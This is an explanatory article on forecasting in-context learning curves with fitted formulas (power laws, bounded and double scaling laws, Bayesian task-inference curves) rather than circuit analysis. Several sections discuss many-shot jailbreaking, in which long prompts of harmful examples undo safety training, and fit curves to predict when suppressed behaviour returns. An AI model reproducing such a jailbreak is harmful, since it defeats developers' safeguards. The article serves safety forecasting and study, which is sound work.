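# Forecasting in-context learning from fitted curves instead of circuits

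## What is an in-context learning curve, and why model it without a mechanism?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by material in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training). This material is usually a series of worked examples. A user who wants past tenses can write "Input: walk, Output: walked", add a few similar pairs, and end with an input that has no output; a capable model continues the pattern. Each worked example is called a shot, and n is the number of shots. A prompt without examples is zero-shot, one with a handful is few-shot, and one with dozens or hundreds is many-shot.

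An in-context learning curve plots a measure of behaviour, such as accuracy or the probability of the demonstrated answer, against n. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) measured one for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, averaging over six tasks: antonyms, capital cities, past tenses, English to French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number.

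| Shots | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.3% | 42.4% | 77.7% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 89.6% |

We can describe such a curve by where it starts, how fast it changes and where it levels off. This one starts near zero, mostly because the model repeats the input when nothing in the prompt shows what the user wants. The low start is therefore weak evidence about whether the model knows the past tense of "walk". The curve rises fastest at the beginning, where the first example adds 42 percentage points, while going from eight examples to 16 adds only about four. It levels off just under 90%, but this is an average across tasks. With 16 examples, the model scored 97% on capitals and 81% on doubling.

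Other curves start slowly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say a given statement, and tracked the probability of the answer that fits a particular personality. They chose personalities that the models rarely express unprompted, such as one that believes life has no meaning. Over up to 128 shots, the probability barely moved at first, then climbed quickly around 0.5, and then flattened. The speed of learning on an S-shaped curve like this has two parts, how many shots it takes to reach the climb and how steep the climb is.

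### Probability, NLL and log-odds

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers can measure the probability of the demonstrated answer, which gives more detail than marking answers right or wrong. If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.2 while another answer remains more likely, accuracy stays the same.

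Two transformations of the probability p recur in this field. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln p, so a lower value means a more likely answer. It is convenient for answers of several tokens because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their NLLs add. The log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at p = 0.5, negative below it and positive above.

| Probability of the answer | NLL | Log-odds |
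|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 |

When an answer is unlikely, its NLL is close to the negative of its log-odds. The two measures differ much more near certainty, where raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the NLL by less than 0.01 but raises the log-odds by 2.3.

The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of a curve. Suppose the log-odds of an answer rise from −4.6 to 4.6 in ten equal steps. This is a straight line on the log-odds scale but an S-shaped curve on the probability scale. The probability is 0.14 after three steps, 0.5 after five and 0.86 after seven, so it rises fastest in the middle even though every step adds the same amount to the log-odds. Novikov (2026) makes this point more generally in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a mathematical study that covers systems from rats in mazes to neural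 networks: some features of learning curves come from the measurement scale and not from how the learning works. By itself, an abrupt switch in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt event inside the model.

### Fitting and forecasting

To fit a curve is to choose a formula with a few adjustable numbers and find the values that bring it closest to the measurements. One of the oldest forms, which Novikov takes as a starting point, has exactly one number for each of the three features:

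x(n) = x∞ + (x₀ − x∞) e^(−γn)

The starting value is x₀, the final level is x∞ and the rate is γ. For the word-mapping results above, with a start of 0.3%, a final level of 89.6% and a rate chosen to match the 42.4% measured at one shot, the formula predicts 82.6% at four shots and 89.1% at eight. The model scored 77.7% and 85.1%, so the measured curve approaches its final level more slowly than the exponential does. Formulas that decay more slowly, especially power laws, are therefore natural candidates. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) adds a family of curves derived from Bayes' theorem.

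Interpolation uses a fitted formula within the range of n that the measurements cover. Extrapolation uses it beyond that range, and only extrapolation is a forecast. Between two measured points, the data constrain the curve from both sides, so quite different formulas will give similar values there, and anyone in doubt can check the neighbouring measurements. Beyond the last measured point, only the formula determines where the curve goes.

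The final level of the exponential just described came from the 32-shot result, which a forecaster would not have. Someone with only the zero-shot and one-shot scores could fit an exponential exactly through both with a ceiling of either 60% or 100%, and those scores contain almost no information about which ceiling is right.

Arora and colleagues test interpolation and extrapolation separately on small models that they trained on artificial data. For interpolation, they fit each formula to a whole curve and measure the error. For extrapolation, they fit it to the first 5% of the points and measure the error on the other 95%. The extrapolation test is much harsher, and it corresponds to practical use.

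### Two routes to a prediction

A researcher could try to predict how a model will behave at 200 shots by studying its circuits, the sets of components that carry out particular computations inside it. For in-context learning, the components of most interest are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. Given a text of the form A, B, …, A, the head predicts B (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as in the two-layer models where researchers first found them.

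The route has three steps. First, the researcher finds the heads responsible. Second, the researcher measures the size of each head's effect. The standard tool for this is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with one component's internal values (its activations) replaced by values from a reference run, and takes the difference in some output measure, such as the log-odds of the answer. Third, the researcher adds up the effects to get the size of the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that addition is reasonable to try because each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running total that all later layers read, so the final internal state is a sum of contributions.

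However, behaviour is not itself such a sum. Later components respond nonlinearly to what earlier ones have written, and several components can do the same job, so removing one of them shows little effect. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. Share of variance is different from share of a rise in log-odds, but a similar shortfall in the latter would spoil a forecast. Suppose that 50 examples raise a model's log-odds from −4.6 to 0, an even chance. An account that recovered 70% of that rise would stop at −1.4, predicting a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.5. Effects measured at eight shots also may not hold at 200, so a forecast for 200 shots needs a theory of how each head's contribution grows with the prompt.

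A phenomenological model is a formula fitted to observed behaviour that makes no claim about the internal mechanism that produces it. The researcher measures the curve at small n, fits the formula and extends it. Arora and colleagues describe their work as an account of behaviour without reference to model internals. The method needs only the probabilities of a model's outputs, so it works on models whose weights only the developer can inspect.

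Physicists have often found laws before they could explain them. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, was useful long before anyone could derive it from the motion of molecules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists it with the laws of Kepler, Hooke and Ohm among regularities that scientists found by measurement and explained later. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) draws the same parallel with thermodynamics, which engineers applied to steam before statistical mechanics explained it in terms of microscopic behavior. These examples show that a law can be good without a mechanism, but they aren't evidence that any particular formula for in-context learning is such a law.

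A good fit also does not reveal the mechanism. Novikov shows that three distinct mechanisms generate learning curves of indistinguishable shape, and concludes that a learner's internal structure cannot be judged from an observed curve. This similarity is convenient for forecasting but a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes to infer a model's inner workings from its fitted parameters.

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. The vector is often the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that don't. Steering intervenes on the model's internals, but its strength is a single number that the experimenter sets, so a behavioural formula can include it as a variable alongside n.

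### What a forecast is for

The everyday use of a fitted curve is to predict whether more examples will improve results enough to be worth adding. Each example, or shot, makes the prompt longer and more expensive to run, and someone has to collect and label it. One reason Arora and colleagues give for modelling the curve is to help decide whether to use many shots after testing only a few.

Published results give no rule of thumb for whether more examples will help. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that a version of Llama-2 adapted to long prompts kept improving past 2,000 examples. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) found that when small open models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a few representative examples worked as well as larger sets or better. On classifying rows of tables, *MachineLearningLM*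 (2025) found that going from 8 to 512 examples improved accuracy by about 1.8% for o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini, but by more than 15% for a model with extra training on this kind of task.

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) reports scores on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B gained 0.035 from its first four examples but only 0.021 from the 48 added between 16 and 64 shots. GLM-4.7 Flash peaked at 0.748 with 16 shots and fell to 0.723 by 64. On the same data, TabPFN-3 Plus, a specialised model for tables, rose from 0.696 at four shots to 0.845 at 64, so the added examples still contained useful information that the language models failed to use. These studies differ in task, model and measure, so their figures can't be compared directly, but together they make it hard to defend any fixed number of examples as enough. That number has to be estimated from the curve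 for the specific model and task.

The second use concerns safety. Developers train models to avoid certain behaviours, but a long prompt containing many examples of a suppressed behaviour can undo some of that training and bring the behaviour back. This is called many-shot jailbreaking. It has a learning curve, which developers want to use to predict the prompt length at which the behaviour becomes likely again. Arora and colleagues add a related decision about how much further training is needed to keep the behaviour suppressed.

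Tests on short prompts can badly mislead a developer. Bigelow and colleagues warn that behaviour might change suddenly and dramatically once the amount of context passes a threshold, and they suggest that predicting this threshold could help developers control models safely. In the ten-step illustration above, the probability of the behaviour rises only from 0.01 to 0.06 in the first two steps, so a tester could easily conclude that the model's behaviour is stable. By then, however, the log-odds have covered a fifth of their full range and two-fifths of the distance to an even chance.

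## Does error fall as a power law in the number of examples?

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, fitted a power law to in-context learning curves. Their subject was many-shot jailbreaking, but they found the same kind of curve on ordinary question-answering tasks. Their formula is

NLL = C n^(−α) + F

Here NLL is an average over many test questions. (The original paper writes K for F.)

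### The three fitted numbers

The floor F is the NLL that would remain after an unlimited number of examples. A floor above zero is to be expected when a question has several acceptable answers, because no number of examples can make one wording certain. The amplitude C is the gap between the NLL at one shot and the floor. The exponent α sets how quickly the gap shrinks as examples are added. Doubling the number of shots multiplies it by 2^(−α).

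If C = 8, α = 0.5 and F = 0, the formula becomes 8/√n. NLL then halves with every fourfold increase in examples and reaches 1 at 64 shots. The table compares this curve with one that has the same exponent and the same value at one shot, but a floor of 1 (C = 7, F = 1). The probabilities are e^(−NLL).

| Shots | NLL, no floor | Probability | NLL, floor of 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | 0.0003 |
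| 4 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 4.50 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 2.75 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.88 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.44 | 0.24 |

Researchers usually plot such curves on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Without a floor, the curve becomes ln NLL = ln C − α ln n, a straight line with slope −α. With a floor, the line bends and flattens towards F. In the table, going from one shot to four lowers the second curve by 44%, while going from 64 to 256 lowers it by only 23%. The floor also caps the probability, in this case at 0.37. The bend is easy to miss over a short range, and a forecaster who wrongly assumes F is zero will overestimate how much additional examples help.

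Forecasts are also sensitive to the exponent. With C = 8 and no floor, bringing NLL down to 1 takes 8^(1/α) shots, which is 32 shots when α is 0.6, 64 when it is 0.5, and 4,096 when it is 0.25.

The formula breaks down at zero shots. Dividing 8 by the square root of zero gives an infinite NLL, which would mean that the model assigns the answer zero probability before it sees an example, whereas real models assign it a small probability. The "intercept" of a line on log-log axes is its value at n = 1, where ln n is zero. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of zero-shot likelihood, but strictly it describes behaviour after one example. The difference matters when researchers use the intercept to judge the effects of safety training.

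### The 2024 measurements

Anil and colleagues asked five models yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits such as psychopathy. The models were Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. Once there were enough examples, the NLL of all five followed a straight line on log-log axes, so the simple power law describes the later part of the curve better than the beginning. About 128 shots were enough for all five models to adopt the behaviour.

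"Many-shot Jailbreaking" then tested the base model of Claude 2.0 (the model before fine-tuning) on six harmless benchmarks: LogiQA (logical reasoning), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, and CREAK (checking claims about people and things). Power laws described these curves too, which the paper presents as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share mechanisms. That evidence is fairly weak, given Novikov's result that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. The fits are better evidence that the formula isn't specific to harmful behaviour.

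The measurements took little compute because a single pass through a prompt with 128 worked examples gives a whole curve. The model assigns a probability to each answer based on the examples before it. The same questions also appear at many positions, which reduces noise. However, neighbouring points on the averaged curve then share most of their data, so their smoothness is less impressive than it would be if each point came from a separate experiment.

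The evidence for a power law is stronger on the personality questions than on long free-form answers. The personality questions have one-word answers, and their plotted NLLs span several factors of ten. For long free-form answers, the NLL adds up over every token of one specific response, and the plotted values lie roughly between 400 and 560. Almost any slowly falling curve looks straight on log-log axes over such a narrow range.

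In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models generally had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. If C is 8 and there is no floor, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the number of examples needed to reach an NLL of 1. Anil and colleagues concluded from this that larger models might be more susceptible to many-shot jailbreaking.

The five models used in these fits are all several generations old. No one appears to have published a refit of the formula to the frontier models of 2026, although system cards, the reports developers release with new models, may contain relevant measurements. The old exponents may not apply to current models.

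### A finite starting point

Anil and colleagues also proposed a bounded power law, which avoids the infinite value at zero shots:

NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + F

At zero shots this equals C + F. The new parameter, n_c, is roughly the number of shots at which the curve bends. On log-log axes, the curve is nearly flat well below n_c and close to an ordinary power law well above it. With C = 4, n_c = 4, α = 0.5 and F = 0, the NLL is 4 at zero shots, 3.58 at one, 0.97 at 64 and 0.50 at 256. The simple law 8/√n gives nearly the same values at 64 and 256 shots but 8 at one shot. Measurements at large n therefore can't establish the zero-shot NLL, and a simple power law fitted to them will estimate it poorly.

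They tried the bounded law on the psychopathy questions, with several sizes of model from a family older than Claude 2.0, and it fitted well even at small n. They acknowledged that it might fit well simply because it has four adjustable parameters instead of three.

### Does the exponent depend on model size?

A further extension, the double scaling law, describes models of different sizes with one formula. Writing M for the number of parameters (weights) in the model:

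NLL = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_M (1 + M/M_c)^(−α_M)

The first term is the bounded power law without its floor. The second term replaces the floor with a quantity that falls as the model grows. Anil and colleagues found that this formula, which has six fitted numbers, accurately described results on TruthfulQA and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but not on the psychopathy questions.

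Under the double law, every model has the same shot exponent, α_n, so larger models start and end with lower error but don't learn faster from examples. This conflicts with their separate fits to each Claude 2.0 model, in which the exponent grew with model size.

Floors could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the NLL after n examples is 8/√n plus a floor, which is 4 for a small model and 1 for a large one. Between one example and 64, the small model's NLL falls from 12 to 5 and the large model's from 9 to 2. A researcher who ignored the floors and drew a straight log-log line through each pair of points would get an exponent of 0.21 for the small model and 0.36 for the large one, even though the true exponent is 0.5 for both. The fits to individual models would show this pattern if they underestimated the floors. The two results also come from different families of models and partly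 from different tasks, so each may be correct for the models and tasks it covers.

Whether the curve has a floor matters to a developer who wants to know if a small model is safe at every prompt length. In the example just given, the large model reaches an NLL of 3 after 16 shots, but the small model never does, because its floor is 4. If size affected only the exponent and there were no floor, the small model would also reach 3, with a longer prompt.

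### Earlier evidence from text and time series

Power laws in context length predate this work. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, gave further training on long texts to Llama 2 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They measured loss, the average NLL per token, on ordinary text that they had kept out of training. As the amount of context c grew to as much as 32,768 tokens, the loss followed

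L(c) = (a/c)^β + γ

where β is the exponent, γ is the floor and a sets the scale. For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplied the part above the floor by about 0.7, so the exponent was close to 0.5. The total loss falls much more slowly than that. If the loss were 1.60 and the floor 1.50, for instance, doubling the context would lower the loss only to 1.57.

Larger models had larger exponents here as well. Xiong and colleagues accounted for floors by fitting a separate one for each model size, although an exponent and a floor can be hard to separate in any fit. Their result is evidence against the double law's assumption of a constant exponent, but it comes from continuous text rather than worked examples.

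The power law may partly reflect the structure of text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates power laws in test error to two properties of natural language. It also notes that others have found power laws in artificial data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs, so language cannot be the only source.

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*. They gave LLaMA-13b, a model trained on text, long series of numbers from physical and mathematical systems and had it predict the next value without instructions. Each observed time step plays a role similar to a shot. One task used Markov chains, systems that jump between a few states with fixed probabilities. They generated those probabilities at random, so the model could hardly have memorised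 them.

Liu and colleagues knew the true rule for each system, so they could measure how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the correct ones. For most systems, including the Markov chains and several chaotic systems, this error fell roughly as a power of the number of steps observed. On the Markov chains and a noisy model of population growth, the curves resembled those of standard statistical methods built for such data. The error levelled off after about 100 steps for two kinds of Brownian motion, a random walk in which the values can drift indefinitely. They attribute this to the drift, since a Brownian path keeps reaching new values, while the other systems settle into a stable distribution of values, so old observations remain relevant.

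Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, reproduced a power law of this kind with a simple rule. Their program searches the earlier part of a series for the stretch that most closely resembles the latest few values, then copies the values that followed it. The program isn't trained and is given no other information about the system. A longer series contains more stretches, so the best match gets closer and the prediction improves.

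The dimension of a chaotic system's attractor, the set of states the system moves within, determines how fast the error falls. If the dimension is d, the typical distance from one state to its nearest neighbour among L observed states shrinks as L^(−1/d). The one-step error is on average proportional to that distance, so the predicted exponent is 1/d. Halving the error takes four times as much data for a two-dimensional attractor and 16 times as much for a four-dimensional one. Across a set of chaotic systems, the measured exponents and 1/d had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

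This makes it risky to treat an exponent as a measure of how good a model is at learning. The copying rule is identical for every system, and its exponent varies only because the data vary. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that their account partly explains the results of Liu and colleagues, but they leave strongly random systems such as the Markov chains unexplained. (The resemblance between their rule and an induction head raises the separate question of whether attention heads can produce such a law.)

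### Newer work on language tasks, functions and tables

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, modelled task scores directly instead of NLL. They used Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and prompts with up to 511 examples. Because a score can't exceed 1, the part of their formula that depends on context levels off:

1 − exp(−B (c/c₀)^β)

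Here c is the prompt length in tokens, and B, c₀ and β are fitted. The full formula multiplies this context term by a similar term for training compute and by a penalty for prompts that exceed the model's context limit. The gap between the context term and its maximum shrinks as the exponential of a power, which is eventually faster than any power law. So a power law in NLL doesn't imply that the error rate on the task also follows one.

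Montgomery and colleagues also tested extrapolation by fitting the formula only to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, then predicting the scores on longer ones. The mean absolute errors were 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common-sense reasoning and 0.006 for translation. These are good forecasts, but they were relatively easy to make because gains saturated quickly, leaving the curves nearly flat. They warn that their assumptions may fail for many-shot jailbreaking.

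Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models between 0 and 49 input-output pairs from an unknown mathematical function and asked for the output at a new input. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions with a chosen smoothness. This let them compare the models with a statistical method that was given the smoothness in advance. The models' errors generally approached that method's as examples accumulated, and stayed well below the error expected from copying the output of the nearest input. Error fell faster for smoother functions, another sign that the rate of learning depends on the data. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model was not significantly better than the 14-billion one.

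The experiment also shows how noise can create an error floor. Akata and colleagues added random noise to every output, so even someone who knew the function exactly would have an average error of about 0.025. Always guessing zero, the average output, would give an error of about 0.036. Learning the function can reduce the error from that baseline by only about 30%, which leaves very little range for identifying a power law.

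Research on tables uses the term "scaling law" more loosely. *MachineLearningLM* reports a "many-shot scaling law" for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was further trained on millions of artificial table tasks. Here the term means that accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 8 to 1,024. A steady rise is compatible with many formulas and doesn't give a forecast for 2,000 examples.

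*Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) fits a power law to the fall in median error as a pool of labelled rows grows, rather than as examples are added to the prompt. For each question, the system searches the pool for relevant rows and puts those in the prompt. A larger pool did not help when rows were picked at random. Adding more retrieved rows to the prompt often stopped helping, and for most datasets a few dozen were enough. This is consistent with Zhang and Gilpin's copying rule, in which more data help by supplying closer matches. For forecasting, examples must be chosen the same way along the whole curve, because a curve measured with random examples is a poor guide to error with retrieved ones.

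Some specialised models for tables can use far more examples than any language model discussed so far. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that several continued to improve up to around one million rows of context on some tasks. The trends varied widely between models, even within one family, and larger versions did not consistently gain more from additional context. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the link between size and exponent in the Claude 2.0 family holds for other models, and they need to fit a separate curve for each one.

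## Can Bayes' theorem give the shape of the curve?

Researchers adopted the power law because it fitted their measurements. Arora and colleagues instead derive a curve from an assumption about how a model uses its examples. They assume the model behaves as if it were using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities when evidence arrives, to work out which of several familiar tasks the prompt contains.

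The idea goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Most documents in a model's training data keep to one subject and form. A short biography typically moves from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that predicts the next word well has to infer the kind of document from the earlier words. Xie and colleagues argue that the model uses the same ability on worked examples. From "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it infers that the task is to give nationalities, and it completes "Marie Curie was" accordingly. On this view, the model uses the prompt to identify a task it learned in training and doesn't learn a new one.

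Some examples are better evidence than others. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", but "Australia → Sydney" fits only the second. This illustration comes from *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026). In the paper's test, given eight examples that matched countries to sports, Qwen-30B-A3B was right 56% of the time when the examples pointed clearly to one rule and 16% when several rules fitted.

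### The derivation

Suppose a model knows M tasks. Before the model sees any examples, task m has prior probability ρ_m. If m is the right task, the demonstrated answer in each example has probability P_m.

1. If the examples are identical and independent, n of them together have probability P_m^n under task m.
2. Multiplying by the prior gives the task a weight of ρ_m P_m^n.
3. Dividing this weight by the sum of the weights of all the tasks gives the posterior, the probability of task m after n examples. This step is Bayes' theorem.
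4. The probability of the demonstrated answer in the next example is the average of the P_m, with each task counted in proportion to its posterior.

Writing Σ for a sum over all the tasks, the result is

p(n) = Σ ρ_m P_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m P_m^n

"Identical" is a strong assumption because it means that the prompt repeats the same example. Arora and colleagues need it because the prediction is a ratio, and with varied examples the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. They still fit the formula to prompts with varied examples, where it is an approximation. "Independent" means that once the task is known, one example carries no information about another. The derivation also assumes that the prompt affects the next answer only through the posterior, which rules out copying an answer from a similar earlier example.

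### Two practical changes

With five tasks, the formula has 30 adjustable numbers, made up of five priors and 25 per-example probabilities. There are 25 because examples from each task have some probability under every task. With M tasks, the total is M² + M. A curve made from one task's examples levels off at that task's own probability, so M of the M² probabilities can be read fairly directly from the data. The others affect only how the curve reaches that level, and a fit can give them almost arbitrary values.

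Arora and colleagues therefore tie parameters. In their main version, examples from a task have one probability under their own task and a shared probability under all the others. This leaves 3M parameters for M tasks. The efficiency coefficient K, explained below, brings the total to 3M + 1, or 16 for five tasks.

Tying made little difference to how well the formula fitted whole curves, but it made forecasts much more accurate. Arora and colleagues measure error by NRMSE, the root mean squared error divided by the mean of the observed values. On their synthetic data, the NRMSE on whole curves was 0.027 for the untied version and 0.028 for the tied version. When they extrapolated from the first 5% of each curve, it was 0.182 for the untied version and 0.049 for the tied version.

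The other change concerns the strength of each example. A real example may contain many tokens, and a language model can update after every one. Arora and colleagues multiply n by K to allow for this:

p(n) = Σ ρ_m P_m^(Kn+1) / Σ ρ_m P_m^(Kn)

With K = 2, each example counts as two, and with K = 0.05, 20 examples count as one. Only K = 1 follows from the derivation. Any other value is an empirical correction, like the fitted exponent of a power law.

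K can compensate for several departures from the assumptions. Suppose the right task gives every answer a probability of 0.9, while a rival task gives half the answers 0.1 and the other half 0.5, an average of 0.3. The two kinds of example multiply the odds in favour of the right task by 9 and 1.8, or about fourfold per example over a long prompt. With K = 1, the formula uses the average probabilities and only triples the odds per example, but K ≈ 1.27 raises this to the correct rate. K also depends heavily on the task. In fits to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.03 on questions about narcissism to 1.5 on LogiQA, so it is risky to read K as a general measure of how well a model learns from examples.

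### A case with two tasks

Tying also simplifies the mathematics. Rival tasks that share one probability act as a single rival whose prior is the sum of theirs, so the curve for any one task needs only two probabilities: P₊ under the demonstrated task and P₋ under the rival. If ρ is the prior of the demonstrated task, the odds in its favour after n examples are

posterior odds = ρ/(1−ρ) × (P₊/P₋)^(Kn)

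With P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.3, a prior of 0.01 and K = 1, the odds start at 1 to 99 and triple with every example.

| Shots | Posterior odds | Posterior | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 66 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 596 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Because the odds grow exponentially, the log-odds rise in equal steps and the probability of the answer follows an S-shaped curve, here between 0.3 and 0.9. The steepest part comes where the odds are even, at about 4.2 shots. In general, this point is at

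n = ln((1−ρ)/ρ) / (K ln(P₊/P₋))

Reducing the prior from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the point of even odds only to 6.3 shots. Ambiguous examples delay it far more. If P₋ were 0.8 instead of 0.3, each example would multiply the odds by only 1.125, and reaching even odds from a prior of 0.01 would take 39 shots. With a prior above 0.5, the curve is past its steepest point before the first example, so the same formula can describe curves that rise fastest at the start.

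Near the plateau, each additional example cuts the remaining gap to about a third. The gap is 0.009 at eight shots, 0.003 at nine and 0.001 at ten. By contrast, a power law with an exponent of 0.5 would need 72 shots in total to cut the eight-shot gap to a third.

### Where the exponential tail comes from

Tong and colleagues prove that the curve still approaches its plateau exponentially when the examples vary, for any finite list of tasks that produce distinguishable examples. Each example shifts the log-odds between a wrong task and the right one by a different amount, but over a long prompt the average shift settles at a constant in favour of the right task, so the odds against every wrong task grow exponentially. The proof applies only once there are "enough" examples, and they don't specify how many, so it supports the shape of the tail better than the shape of the early curve.

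In the same analysis, a written instruction multiplies the prior odds by a fixed factor, which the examples eventually outweigh. Tong and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B-A22B with three-digit addition problems that showed a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign but still gave the sum as the answer. The misleading sign strongly influenced the output at first, but its influence shrank as the number of examples rose to 50. When the wrong sign varied at random between examples, its influence grew instead, but their convergence theorem excludes that case.

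The finite list of tasks is essential, though. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) study linear regression, where a task is a set of numbers that can take any values, so there are always rival tasks extremely close to the right one. With five such numbers, almost no prior information and a standard amount of noise, an ideal Bayesian learner has an expected squared error of 5/(n − 6) after n examples, for n above six. That is 0.114 after 50 examples, 0.053 after 100 and 0.026 after 200. Doubling the examples roughly halves the error, which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1.

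Bayes' theorem therefore does not determine the shape of the curve by itself. A short list of distinct tasks leads to an exponential tail, while a continuous range of tasks can lead to a power law. It is unclear which better describes what a language model has learned from the web. Bigelow and colleagues later kept the Bayesian odds but let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, instead of in proportion to it.

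### A check on data with known priors

Arora and colleagues tested whether the fitted parameters measure what they are named after. They used GINC, artificial data that Xie and colleagues designed for studying in-context learning, and generated text from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between internal states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. Each document came from one of the five models, chosen with equal probability, so the true prior of each was 0.2.

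They then trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters on this text. The examples in each test prompt came from the same hidden Markov model, and each example was 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. The in-context learning curve plotted the probability of the correct last token against the number of examples. Models with one or two layers did not learn from the examples, so the results cover those with three or more.

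The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, and closer to uniform when the examples were longer. This is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass. Priors must add up to one, and the five sources were built the same way, so almost any fit that treats similar curves alike will put each prior near 0.2. Recovering unequal priors, such as 0.6 for one source and 0.1 for each of the others, would be much stronger evidence.

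The results for K are more informative because theory gave a reason to expect them. K rose with the length of the examples. In the analysis by Xie and colleagues, every token in an example adds evidence about the task, while the unnatural transition between examples adds a roughly fixed amount of confusion. For instance, a biography would rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples should therefore each add more net evidence. K also tended to rise with the number of layers, but all the models in that comparison had the same number of training steps, which left the smaller ones undertrained.

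### What a curve can reveal about its parameters

A complete S-shaped curve determines all four numbers in the two-task formula, except for one ambiguity. The level before the rise gives P₋ and the plateau gives P₊. The steepness of the rise then gives K, and its position gives the prior. Swapping the two probabilities along with the two priors leaves the curve unchanged, so Arora and colleagues require a task's own probability to be the larger one.

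When only part of the curve is available, a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. For example, suppose two models both have P₊ = 0.9 and P₋ = 0.3. Model A has a prior of 0.001 and K = 0.2. Model B has a larger prior, 0.005, but learns more slowly, with K = 0.05.

| Shots | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.305 | 0.345 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
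| Model B | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.305 | 0.309 | 0.344 | 0.630 |

The two curves differ by at most about 0.002 over the first ten shots, but at 50 shots one model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 0.89 and the other 0.34. No realistic measurement of the first ten shots would distinguish them. Arora and colleagues tested real models with 50 prompts per model and dataset. If the probability varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 prompts would have a standard error of 0.028, more than ten times the 0.002 difference between the curves. Those ten shots also wouldn't distinguish either model from one with a prior of zero, which would never adopt the behaviour.

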